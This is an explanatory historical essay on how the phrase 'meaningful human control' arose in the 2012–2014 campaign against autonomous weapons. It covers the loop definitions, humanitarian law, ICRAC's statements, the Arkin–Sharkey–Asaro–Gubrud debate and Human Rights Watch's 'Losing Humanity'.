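# How the phrase "meaningful human control" was coined in the campaign against killer robots, 2012–2014

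## The weapons, the law and the organisations in 2012

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the international debate about autonomous weapons, which their opponents also call killer robots. It refers to the role that people must keep in the use of force. The British weapons-policy organisation Article 36 put the phrase forward in April 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack, and within about a year the phrase was in general use among opponents of the weapons. In 2014 Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that speakers at the first UN meeting on the subject had referred to the phrase many times.

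By the end of 2012, the people behind the phrase "meaningful human control" had a definition of the weapons they opposed, and several had already helped win treaty bans on other weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, a New York-based NGO that wanted the weapons banned, had endorsed this definition. Christof Heyns, a law professor, was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. He cautioned that "autonomous" in robotics means that a machine can work in an open, changing environment by taking in data from its sensors and adjusting what it does, and does not imply free will or moral agency. An automatic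 machine, such as a household appliance, needs a structured and predictable environment.

Soldiers and campaigners alike described the human share in an attack by asking where the person stood in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the definitions that most later campaign documents followed:

- With a person *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only on a human order. The American Predator and Reaper drones worked this way. The aircraft helped to find the target, and a pilot, often on another continent, decided whether to fire.
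- With a person *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks by itself, and the person can only override it. C-RAM, a gun system that the United States deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, came close to this. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, described its operator as holding a veto and having half a second in which to use it.
- With people *out of the loop*, no one takes part once the weapon is running. The Israeli Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys whatever is sending them.

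Real systems fit these terms loosely. A US Army publication described C-RAM's operator as certifying each target, which would put the person in the loop, but certifying a target in half a second is hard to distinguish from having a chance to veto it. South Korea began testing a sentry robot, the SGR-1, on its border with the North in 2010. The robot detected people by heat and motion and could not fire without a human command, yet the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could decide to fire by itself. The same robot could therefore change category when its mode changed.

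Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop had so little oversight that the machine was effectively on its own. Heyns argued that this might happen often because a robot may decide in nanoseconds, based on information that its supervisor has no practical way to see.

Both also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but the Harpy is a difficult case for that claim. Human Rights Watch put it among the "precursors" on the ground that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all of them. It is not obvious what that control amounts to once a Harpy is in the air. The best defence is probably that whoever launches a Harpy has already chosen the kind of target and the area, though the definition does not settle whether that is enough.

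### The law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how armies may fight, whether or not their cause is just. Its main text on attacks is *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People arguing over autonomous weapons relied on two of the protocol's rules.

Distinction is the rule that the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only against military targets. An army therefore may not use a weapon it cannot aim at a specific military objective, even if it does not intend to hit civilians.

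Proportionality applies when the target itself is lawful. An attacker must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to make this judgement beforehand, and there is no formula for it. Heyns noted that lawyers rely on "common sense" and on what a reasonable military commander would do.

Both rules are part of customary law, so they also bind states that never joined the protocol, including the United States, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017). The ICRC is a humanitarian body based in Geneva, and governments and courts treat its commentaries on this law as authoritative.

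The NGO Article 36 took its name from another provision of the protocol, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's 2006 guide, excerpted in its casebook under the heading *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the purpose is to identify unlawful weapons before they enter the arsenal. The guide says that reviewers should consider how forces will use a weapon as well as its design, and should review it again when someone modifies it.

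In practice states did much less. The treaty article sets no procedure and does not require states to publish their reviews. More than thirty years after the protocol was adopted, Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, found seven states with formal reviews whose details were public: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found few if any cases in which a state had judged a weapon problematic in its own review and then proposed an international rule against it.

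According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator drone after the military armed it with Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed review separately. The combination was a new weapon, and on the ICRC's reading it needed its own review. Autonomy could go unreviewed in the same way if an army added it to a weapon that its lawyers had approved years before.

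### The organisations

The ICRC is the Red Cross organisation, while ICRAC is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics founded in 2009. Heyns described ICRAC's purpose as promoting a ban on autonomous weapons. One of its founders, the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, was among the best-known critics of such weapons. In 2012 the ICRC had not called for a ban, though it had been worried about the subject for longer than any of the others discussed here. In its 1987 commentary on the treaty article, it had already warned of an automated battlefield in which the soldier would matter less and less.

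Human Rights Watch had far more staff and press attention than ICRAC. On 19 November 2012, it published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students and their supervisors research cases for outside partners. Duck of Minerva, a blog by political scientists, commented at the time that Human Rights Watch seemed to be positioning itself to lead a broad coalition, probably with its old partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Within six months it was leading such a coalition.

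Article 36 was effectively one of those partners. The NGO dates from 2011, according to openDemocracy's profile of Thomas Nash, who had been the founding coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition and had earlier worked for the foreign ministries of New Zealand and Canada. Nash set it up with Richard Moyes, a colleague from the cluster munition campaign and an honorary fellow at the University of Exeter. Nash told UNA-UK that they wanted an organisation flexible enough to take on any weapons issue that needed attention. Autonomous weapons were only part of its work, and in 2014 Nash still spent most of his time on the issue of bombing in populated areas.

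Moyes and Nash also wrote about how campaigns succeed. Their 2012 article with Brian Rappert of Exeter and the lawyer Anna Crowe appeared in the ICRC's journal. A good deal of it concerns "framing", the choice of terms in which people come to see a weapon as a problem. The article suggested several framings for autonomous weapons. The machines might kill the wrong people, leave no one accountable, or "offend against an assumption of human control over lethal decisions". In the summer of 2012, they wrote that it was not yet clear which framing would win.

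Diplomats met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that states adopted in Geneva in 1980, with separate protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. By 2012 it had five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Rappert and colleagues thought the CCW was the only existing forum with room to discuss new weapons in any detail, and that it gave NGOs fairly good access. They also expected little from it, because it works by consensus, so a few determined states can keep a subject off the agenda or block a new protocol. Nash complained more bluntly in 2014 that states that wanted a minimal outcome abused the consensus rule.

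### The precedents

The campaigners had already used another route to ban weapons. Anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over an area, had killed civilians for decades before coalitions of NGOs campaigned against them. The coalitions collected evidence of the harm and worked with sympathetic governments, and negotiations outside the CCW then produced a treaty banning each weapon. States adopted the landmine treaty on 18 September 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. By then the Cluster Munition Coalition had around 400 member organisations in some 100 countries.

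During the cluster munition talks, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on landing. Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO, studied one such model, the M-85, with Norway's defence research establishment. Their 2007 report on its reliability in the field helped negotiators reject the argument that self-destruction was a sufficient safeguard. Rappert and Moyes drew a more general lesson from the same talks, in which governments had to justify what they wanted to keep, rather than critics having to prove what should be restricted. The demand that people must control every attack is somewhat similar, although the similarity does not prove that one came from the other.

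The NGO Article 36 linked landmines to armed robots in "Ban autonomous armed robots", a short text that Nash, Moyes and Matthew Bolton published on 5 March 2012 and that Bobillier excerpts in a teaching case for the ICRC. They wrote that a landmine responds with force to the pressure of a foot, and that an armed robot might respond to a shape on an infra-red sensor. In both cases a signal sets off the violence automatically.

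Unlike mines and cluster bombs, autonomous weapons had caused no casualties that campaigners could use as evidence. For an example of a ban made in time, they had to look to the CCW itself, whose states adopted a protocol on 13 October 1995 against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used such a weapon in war. NGOs had played a smaller part in that ban, which came mostly through expert discussion within the CCW. The campaigners of 2012 wanted to combine the early timing of the laser ban with the kind of mass coalition that had formed outside the CCW. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, a veteran of the landmine campaign, said at the launch of the new campaign that the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis (Mines Action Canada, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2013).

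A treaty that names a weapon also needs a clear definition of it. An inspector could identify landmines, cluster bombs and blinding lasers in a warehouse. Heyns thought clear lines were hard to draw in robotics, because development goes in small steps and civilian and military machines use the same parts. The Korean sentry is an example, since changing a setting would switch it from its permitted use to the one campaigners feared.

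### Dates, March 2012 to May 2014

The dates of the UN decisions come from Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, and most of the others from the documents themselves.

- **5 March 2012:** The NGO Article 36 publishes "Ban autonomous armed robots".
- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
- **21 November 2012:** The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.
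- **9 April 2013:** The UN issues Heyns's report.
- **April 2013:** The NGO Article 36 calls for meaningful human control over every individual attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, launches in London.
- **May 2013:** Heyns presents the report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva.
- **November 2013:** The states parties to the CCW agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems".
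- **May 2014:** Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW holds its meeting of experts.

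## The roboticists' argument that people must decide to kill, 2009–2012

When the NGO Article 36 called for meaningful human control in April 2013, members of ICRAC, the academics' group, had been arguing for more than three years that only people should decide to kill. Their reasons, often given in the same text, were that robots could not follow the law of war well enough and that no machine should decide to kill a person, however well it followed the law. In November 2012 one member, the physicist Mark Gubrud, publicly urged the new campaign to build on the second reason because he thought arguments about robots' limitations would fail.

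### ICRAC's statements of 2009 and 2010

In 2004, before the group existed, Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann had called for a ban on "killer robots" and for a human to make the decision to attack, as Gubrud recalled in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* Three years later, in *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. He thought the answer so unclear that using such weapons was unethical. Meanwhile, most of the American armed forces' roadmaps since 2004 had foreseen a staged move from a person in the loop to a person on the loop and then to full autonomy, according to Noel Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010).

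Altmann, Sparrow, Sharkey and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York, founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots and listed five matters to consider. One was a ban on armed autonomous systems, where they wrote that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people" but gave no argument for this. The other four were the risk that robots would make wars easier to start, limits on remote-controlled weapons, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

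A year later, the idea that people must decide to kill had become central. At an ICRAC expert workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010, Gubrud presented the first draft of a new statement and proposed the rule that machines shall not decide to kill as the "kernel" of a future treaty. The participants adopted the Berlin Statement by majority vote. They disagreed about its wording and the ethics behind it, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for, but 21 people signed it. The Berlin Statement calls it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in war. It also requires that at least one human being be personally responsible and legally accountable for the decision in every case.

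In a long footnote, the signatories applied the rule to four kinds of decision: to kill or use lethal force against a person, to injure or incapacitate one, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. They allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary, or where it was needed to protect human life from immediate threats. They did not accept military necessity as an excuse for robots to use force in self-defense. They also expected the rule to make armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, and welcomed that.

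The same footnote contains the wording closest to "meaningful human control". The signatories hoped the rule would help prevent "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. They meant people losing control of war as a whole, a much larger matter than who approves a particular strike. The demand for an accountable person in every case is closer to what the NGO Article 36 asked for in 2013.

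### Arkin's case for ethical robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, disagreed with ICRAC's members. He thought that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

Arkin began his argument with how soldiers behave, citing in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as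 likely to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the law in such conditions, even with training.

A robot, he argued, would have several advantages:

- It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may carry sensors that a soldier lacks, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
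- It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- In a mixed unit, it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations.

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment was the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Gubrud's opposition to autonomous weapons dates from the same incident. He accepted in IEEE Spectrum that human error was probably decisive, but he also blamed the crew for relying too heavily on complex automated systems under time pressure. The case fits both readings because the crew erred while working with the machine. It does not show whether a better machine or a less hurried person would have prevented the deaths.

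Arkin's proposed design included an "ethical governor", software that would block any action that its coded version of the law prohibited. He acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the treaties into rules that a machine could reason with, found a reliable way for it to tell combatants from civilians, or settled how to assign responsibility before a mission. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

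When campaigners began to call for a ban, Arkin responded in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He described his own prototype as "baby-steps", tested only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards and insisted that a human must always bear responsibility for a weapon's use, but he thought a ban premature. If robots could save civilians, he argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them, and he noted that Human Rights Watch had argued similarly for precision-guided bombs in cities. He also held that a ban was the wrong tool because existing law already forbade the use of robots that could not tell civilians from combatants.

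### Sharkey on what robots could not do

Two of ICRAC's founders replied to Arkin in the summer 2012 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the ICRC's journal. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, mostly contested the claim that such robots were on the way. ("Evitable" means avoidable.)

Sharkey thought that robots lacked three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. The first was adequate sensors. Theirs could perhaps tell that something was a human being, but little more; British teenagers, he remarked, beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The second was a legal definition of a civilian precise enough to code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The third was the common-sense understanding of a battlefield that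 lets a soldier interpret what he sees. The Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars, can check whether a signal is friendly, but not whether it comes from an air-defence battery or a school rooftop.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does the least collateral damage. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, an attack near a school with 200 children might kill fifty of them instead of all 200 if the software picked a different bomb. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all if fifty children would die. That means weighing children's lives against a military advantage, and possibly against the anger of the local population. Sharkey called this a qualitative and subjective decision for an accountable commander. He thought Arkin's optimism concerned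 only the easy problem.

His other legal objection concerned accountability. After a mishap, the fault might lie with the commander who sent the robot, the programmer of its mission, the manufacturer, the officials who decided to deploy it, or someone who had tampered with it.

The rest of his article is about language. Sharkey borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who had complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott's remedy was to call it G0034 and see whether anyone was still convinced. Sharkey applied this to the guilt function in Arkin's design, which is a single number, V_guilt. It rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, for which it depends on human input, and the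 rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Once the robot's guilt value passes a fixed threshold, Max_guilt, the robot has no lethal actions available and its weapon stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that cuts out the heating at a set temperature, which nobody would call ethical. If Arkin had named his variable "weapons disabler", few readers would have thought of conscience. Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had also signed the Berlin Statement, repeated the criticism the following year in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013).

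The criticism of the vocabulary is convincing, but it does not refute Arkin's main claim that a robot with a weapons disabler could kill fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Sharkey's stronger objection was that Arkin's software could not sense the world itself and relied on information from sensing systems that others had yet to build.

Sharkey's objection about discrimination depended on the technology of its time. In 2012 he expected robots to have, at most, some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and machine vision has improved far faster than that. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind. The hard proportionality problem has held up better because it does not depend on sensors. Even with perfect information,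 a machine's answer could not be checked, because there is no agreed number of children's deaths that a given military advantage would justify.

### Asaro on why the law needs a human judgement

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He tried to settle the moral question. As long as people discuss only the empirical one, he wrote, they must wait and see whether some clever programmer succeeds.

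Asaro begins with the principle of distinction, arguing that applying it takes judgment. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance sets three requirements for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side at the expense of the other. To apply these requirements, someone has to judge what a person intends and whether he is, for example, only defending himself. Asaro took the ICRC's use of the word "guidance" as a sign that the people applying the text have to interpret it.

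He then argued that the law presupposes human combatants and requires them to deliberate about the lives that would be lost, without prescribing a calculation. By this argument, a machine that reached the same answer as a conscientious officer would still not have done what the law requires of the officer.

Asaro supported this with a comparison to courts. He described due process as the right to question a rule, and whether it fits one's own case, before people who can understand the objection. Replacing judges with software would take that right away even if the software's verdicts were accurate. He saw military command as similar. A commander may pass authority to a subordinate because the subordinate is also a responsible agent, whom the commander must then oversee. Nobody can pass authority to a machine, because a machine cannot be responsible. Asaro concluded that killing without a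 human decision is arbitrary and so violates the right to life, and that the duty not to delegate this decision holds "in each and every case".

Better machines do not change this conclusion, because the argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. If a system could recognise civilians better than any soldier, Asaro wanted it to advise the soldier. He added that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that Arkin worried about. This answers several of Arkin's points well, but it is weaker on speed. It also leaves a problem if the machine's judgments really are better. A person who overrules it will then usually be wrong, and civilians will die as a result, but a person who never overrules it is hardly deciding anything. Asaro accepted this harm in principle, because he held that in matters of justice no level of performance would make a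 machine an acceptable replacement for a human.

The step in Asaro's argument that is easiest to challenge is the inference that the treaties prohibit autonomous weapons because they were written for people. The drafters had only people to write for, and it does not follow that they forbade what they had not imagined. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also deliberated once, before the launch. To rule out such launches, Asaro needs to require that a person consider each use of force separately, the part of his position that the old treaties support least clearly.

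Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American legal scholars who opposed a ban, had written that the moral objection comes down to a principle that people either accept or do not, which makes it difficult to argue about. Asaro answered that the principle was already implicit in the law. He also rejected their assumption that the weapons were inevitable. Many technologies that could be built never come into wide use, he argued, and the landmine treaty had at least made mines harder to sell and harder to use without criticism.

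His article matters for the later phrase because he asked for more than a person's presence. He wrote that one could easily put a poorly trained person in front of a screen that lists targets and have him press a button to approve each one, but that such a person might be "no better than an automaton". He argued that a legitimate decision needs someone with enough time, training and information, whom others can hold to account. In his reply to Anderson and Waxman, he wrote that a human being must be "meaningfully involved" in deciding whether to use lethal force in each case.

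So two elements of the NGO Article 36's formula, the qualifier and the individual case, appeared together in the summer of 2012, in the journal that had published Moyes and Nash that year. Asaro had read Moyes and Nash, since he cited their March 2012 text against armed robots, but his article doesn't establish whether they had read his work.

### Gubrud's essay of 19 November 2012

Gubrud published *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012) on ICRAC's website on the day that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that relied heavily on the human qualities that robots lack. He presented the essay as a personal view that ICRAC had not endorsed, and said he meant it to be "constructively provocative". Most of its first half attacks the legal arguments of his own side.

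The duty to distinguish "at all times" need not rule out a robot that sometimes fails, because soldiers also fail, in smoke or under fire, and the law does not expect perfection of them. The duty also falls on the parties to the conflict, which normally means states. A state, or a commander acting for it, could order a robot to attack only combatants and accept a known risk of error, much as a commander accepts that soldiers may misjudge. On proportionality, Gubrud observed that commanders have little to go on except examples and precedents, and that a programmer could put those in a database. In practice, the prospect of later review disciplines commanders, and people could review a machine's decisions in the same way.

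Comparisons with other weapons further weakened the legal case against autonomous ones. A robot that recognises people carrying weapons looks better than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a house. So does a missile that breaks off its attack when it detects people near the target, although the machine would then in effect be deciding whether to kill. Gubrud also noted that the cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, seeks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators had accepted better targeting as a reason to exempt a weapon. If precision were the real worry about autonomous weapons, he argued, the remedy would be to regulate them and deploy them slowly until the technology was good enough.

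He did not think it was the real worry. People found the idea of a machine deciding to kill abhorrent, and he wanted the campaign to say so and to "declare new principles" without trying to derive them from existing law. He proposed several, which overlapped on purpose:

- **Human control.** Any violent force against a person must be fully under human control, and a human being must make the decision to start it. The rule also covers non-lethal force and attacks on other machines.
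- **Human responsibility.** At least one person, and preferably exactly one, must answer for each decision to use force against a particular person or object at a particular time and place. A commander cannot take on this responsibility in advance for circumstances nobody can foresee, even if the weapon stays within set limits of space and time.
- **Human dignity.** People have a right not to be killed, hurt or threatened on the decision of a machine.
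- **Human sovereignty.** Humanity must not let conflict itself pass into an autonomous technology that it can no longer stop.

The clause about limits of space and time deals with Gubrud's earlier example of a commander who accepts a known risk. The argument from distinction did not exclude that commander, but the new principle does. Gubrud's fear of arms races lay behind the principle. He expected opposing automated forces to interact in ways their separate designers could not predict, and thought a war between them might be very hard to end.

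The essay also contains the exact words "meaningful human control", five months before the NGO Article 36's call. They appear in a passage on guns such as the Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming missiles. Gubrud wrote that events there move too fast for meaningful human control, or even supervision, of the decision to fire. He did not use the phrase as a slogan, and he called his principle simply "human control". The words are ordinary enough that two people could put them together independently, and nothing in the essay suggests any contact with the NGO about them.

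### Inability and principle

If the objection to a robot is that it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, then an army may use the robot once it passes a test of that ability. Arkin accepted such a test and said that the law already required it. Gubrud (2013) saw a related problem for campaigners. If they proved that the weapons were already illegal, they would seem to have shown that no new treaty was necessary. He thought they only needed to show that the weapons threatened human and global security.

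A demand for human control over force, however capable machines become, needs to rest on a principle. The argument that machines are not capable enough supports human control only where humans do better, and only for as long as they do. It could even count against human control if the figures on soldiers' conduct in Iraq are typical and the machines improve. The argument about accountability is partly separate, since it does not depend on the robot's accuracy. But Arkin's answer, that the law should always hold some person responsible, would address much of that concern without requiring anyone to approve each attack.

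The technical objections are still useful, because a government that does not share the principle may agree that present machines are not good enough, and that alone can be reason enough for a moratorium. Sharkey, whose case was mainly technical, ended his article by insisting that humans must make the moral decisions and keep direct control of lethal force. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that they must do so for now.

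One difficulty with the principle is where it comes from. Asaro thought it was already in the law and a treaty would spell it out. In 2012 Gubrud thought a treaty would create it, though Gubrud's *Stopping killer robots* (2014) stressed that demands for human control fit naturally into the traditional law of war. Sparrow, another of ICRAC's founders, later conceded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theoretical case for regarding the weapons as evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but he still thought it strong enough to justify a ban.

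The other difficulty is that they all made exceptions to the principle. The signatories in Berlin allowed automation that protects people from immediate threats. Asaro accepted that a treaty might exempt anti-missile defences. Gubrud thought any credible treaty would have to let guns like the Phalanx fire automatically at weapons heading for places with people in them, provided a human supervised the gun throughout and the crew kept it switched off until warned of an attack. They made these exceptions because a machine can save lives where a person is too slow, which is also one of Arkin's reasons for building the robots.

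## What Human Rights Watch argued in "Losing Humanity"

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on the day that Gubrud advised campaigners to rest their case on principle, but the report argued mostly from what robots could not do. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in the organization's arms division who also taught at the Harvard clinic, wrote it with two of the clinic's students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck. They wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty before anyone had built one. The clause in their definition that matters most for the later phrase "meaningful human control" meant that a weapon could count as fully autonomous even if a person was watching it and could stop it.

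### Sources

Because the weapons had no victims to interview, Docherty and the students worked from documents: American and British military plans, manufacturers' brochures, press reports and the small academic literature on military robots. The only interview in their notes is a telephone call with Noel Sharkey on 6 September 2012. Sharkey also emailed them information and gave the report a technical review. He told them, for instance, that the South Korean government had at first made statements consistent with its border sentry having an automatic mode, and had later removed them from its websites.

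Here the documents do show that one of ICRAC's founders influenced Human Rights Watch. The only technical reviewer thanked in "Losing Humanity" was already a prominent opponent of the weapons, which matters when judging the report's flat statements about what a robot could never do.

### Law, emotion and blame

On distinction and proportionality, "Losing Humanity" largely followed Sharkey and Asaro. Its own emphasis was on a soldier's ability to understand other people. It argued that in wars where fighters don't wear uniforms, a soldier often has to judge what someone intends. One way to do that is to recognise what the person feels, which the report argued a machine without feelings could not do. In its example, adapted from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, a frightened mother runs after her two children near a soldier, shouting at them to stop playing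 with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might see one person running towards it and two others carrying weapons.

The example is vivid, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that a machine must feel fear to recognise it. A machine might learn to do so from faces and movements, and soldiers misread such scenes too.

Human Rights Watch also relied on military necessity, the principle that an army may use only the lethal force it needs to defeat the enemy. It is unlawful to shoot someone who is already out of the fight. A robot sentry that had shot an intruder once would have to tell whether he was badly wounded, slightly wounded, faking or merely knocked over, and Human Rights Watch expected it to shoot again when it should not.

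"Losing Humanity" ended its legal argument with the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. As evidence of public conscience, the report cited a survey that Arkin had helped to run. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, in open war or in covert operations. The report acknowledged that opinion was divided and that the sample was too small to prove much. Of its legal points, the Martens Clause came closest to Gubrud's argument from principle.

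Apart from its legal case, "Losing Humanity" argued that human emotion protects civilians. It conceded some merit to the claim that a robot without fear or rage might behave better than a soldier. But a soldier facing a child with a gun might hold fire, even if the law allowed the shot, and look for a way to capture the child. Troops ordered by a dictator to fire on their own people sometimes turn on him, and robots would not. The report also warned that leaders would go to war more readily if their own soldiers were safe, and that civilians would then bear more of the danger.

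In February 2013, Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, attacked the argument about emotion. Emotions also release "the basest of instincts", he wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013), citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Neither side had figures that could settle this, because surveys like the one Arkin cited from Iraq can count soldiers who admit to mistreating people, but nobody counts the times pity kept a soldier from shooting. The dispute over human qualities continues, and Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubted that he and his critics would ever agree about the potential of such weapons.

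Then there was the question of whom to punish for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot, and found none of them satisfactory:

- A commander who recklessly sent out a robot that he knew might break the law would be liable. A commander who could not foresee the crime, and could not reprogram the robot in the field, would not.
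- A programmer would be criminally liable only for causing the crime on purpose.
- Manufacturers rarely pay for what armies do with their products, and poor or displaced victims are unlikely to sue one in a foreign court.
- Punishing the robot would neither deter other robots nor satisfy the victims.

Schmitt thought this rested on a false premise, since someone always programs the weapon and someone sends it out. An operator who used a weapon that could not recognise civilians in a place full of them would commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so would whoever ordered it. Both sides would punish the reckless commander, but they differ over deaths that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Ordinary weapons cause such deaths too, and the law often punishes no one for them. Human Rights Watch needed to show that autonomy would make them much more common, but it offered little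 evidence.

### "Effectively" out of the loop

"Losing Humanity" extends the term "fully autonomous weapon" to weapons that have a person on the loop but are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited".

Because of that clause, anyone classifying a weapon has to ask what the operator can know, how much time there is, and how many machines the same person is watching, as well as whether a person is present and gives an order or holds a veto. An army could not escape a ban just by putting someone at a console. Two guns with the same override button might fall on opposite sides of the line if one gives its operator ten seconds and a clear picture and the other gives half a second and a symbol on a screen.

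The clause responded to assurances from armed forces. Pentagon planners had written that decisions on force would stay "under human control" for the foreseeable future, while the US Air Force expected people increasingly to be on the loop, monitoring decisions. "Losing Humanity" called such assurances laudable but noted that policy could change. In its press release, Human Rights Watch added that the effectiveness of the oversight was already "questionable".

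Its evidence came mostly from guns and missiles that defend bases, ships and towns against incoming fire, and from experiments with groups of drones.

| System | The person's part | What limits it, according to Human Rights Watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-RAM (United States) | Can veto the machine's choice | About half a second to decide |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Receives a recommendation and gives the command to fire | Must decide almost instantly or the rocket gets through |
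| Mantis (Germany) | "Only has to monitor" | Can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away |
| Drone swarm (United States, in tests) | Commands the whole group from a laptop and a military radio | One person may have to oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft |

The half-second figure comes from a 2010 magazine article by Peter Singer, who gave it as a description, not a test result. He added that few operators would challenge what they took to be the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch connected this with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. The Mantis figure measures how quickly the guns can fire, not how long a person has to stop them. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the person monitoring the system was able to stop them at all.

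Iron Dome is the hardest case to classify. *Losing Humanity* describes its operator as ordering each shot, which puts the operator in the loop, but with hardly more time to decide than the C-RAM operator, who has a veto. Schmitt wrote that Iron Dome could fire automatically while an operator could intervene, which would put the operator on the loop. If two careful accounts of a weapon already in service could disagree about this, the loop was a poor measure of control.

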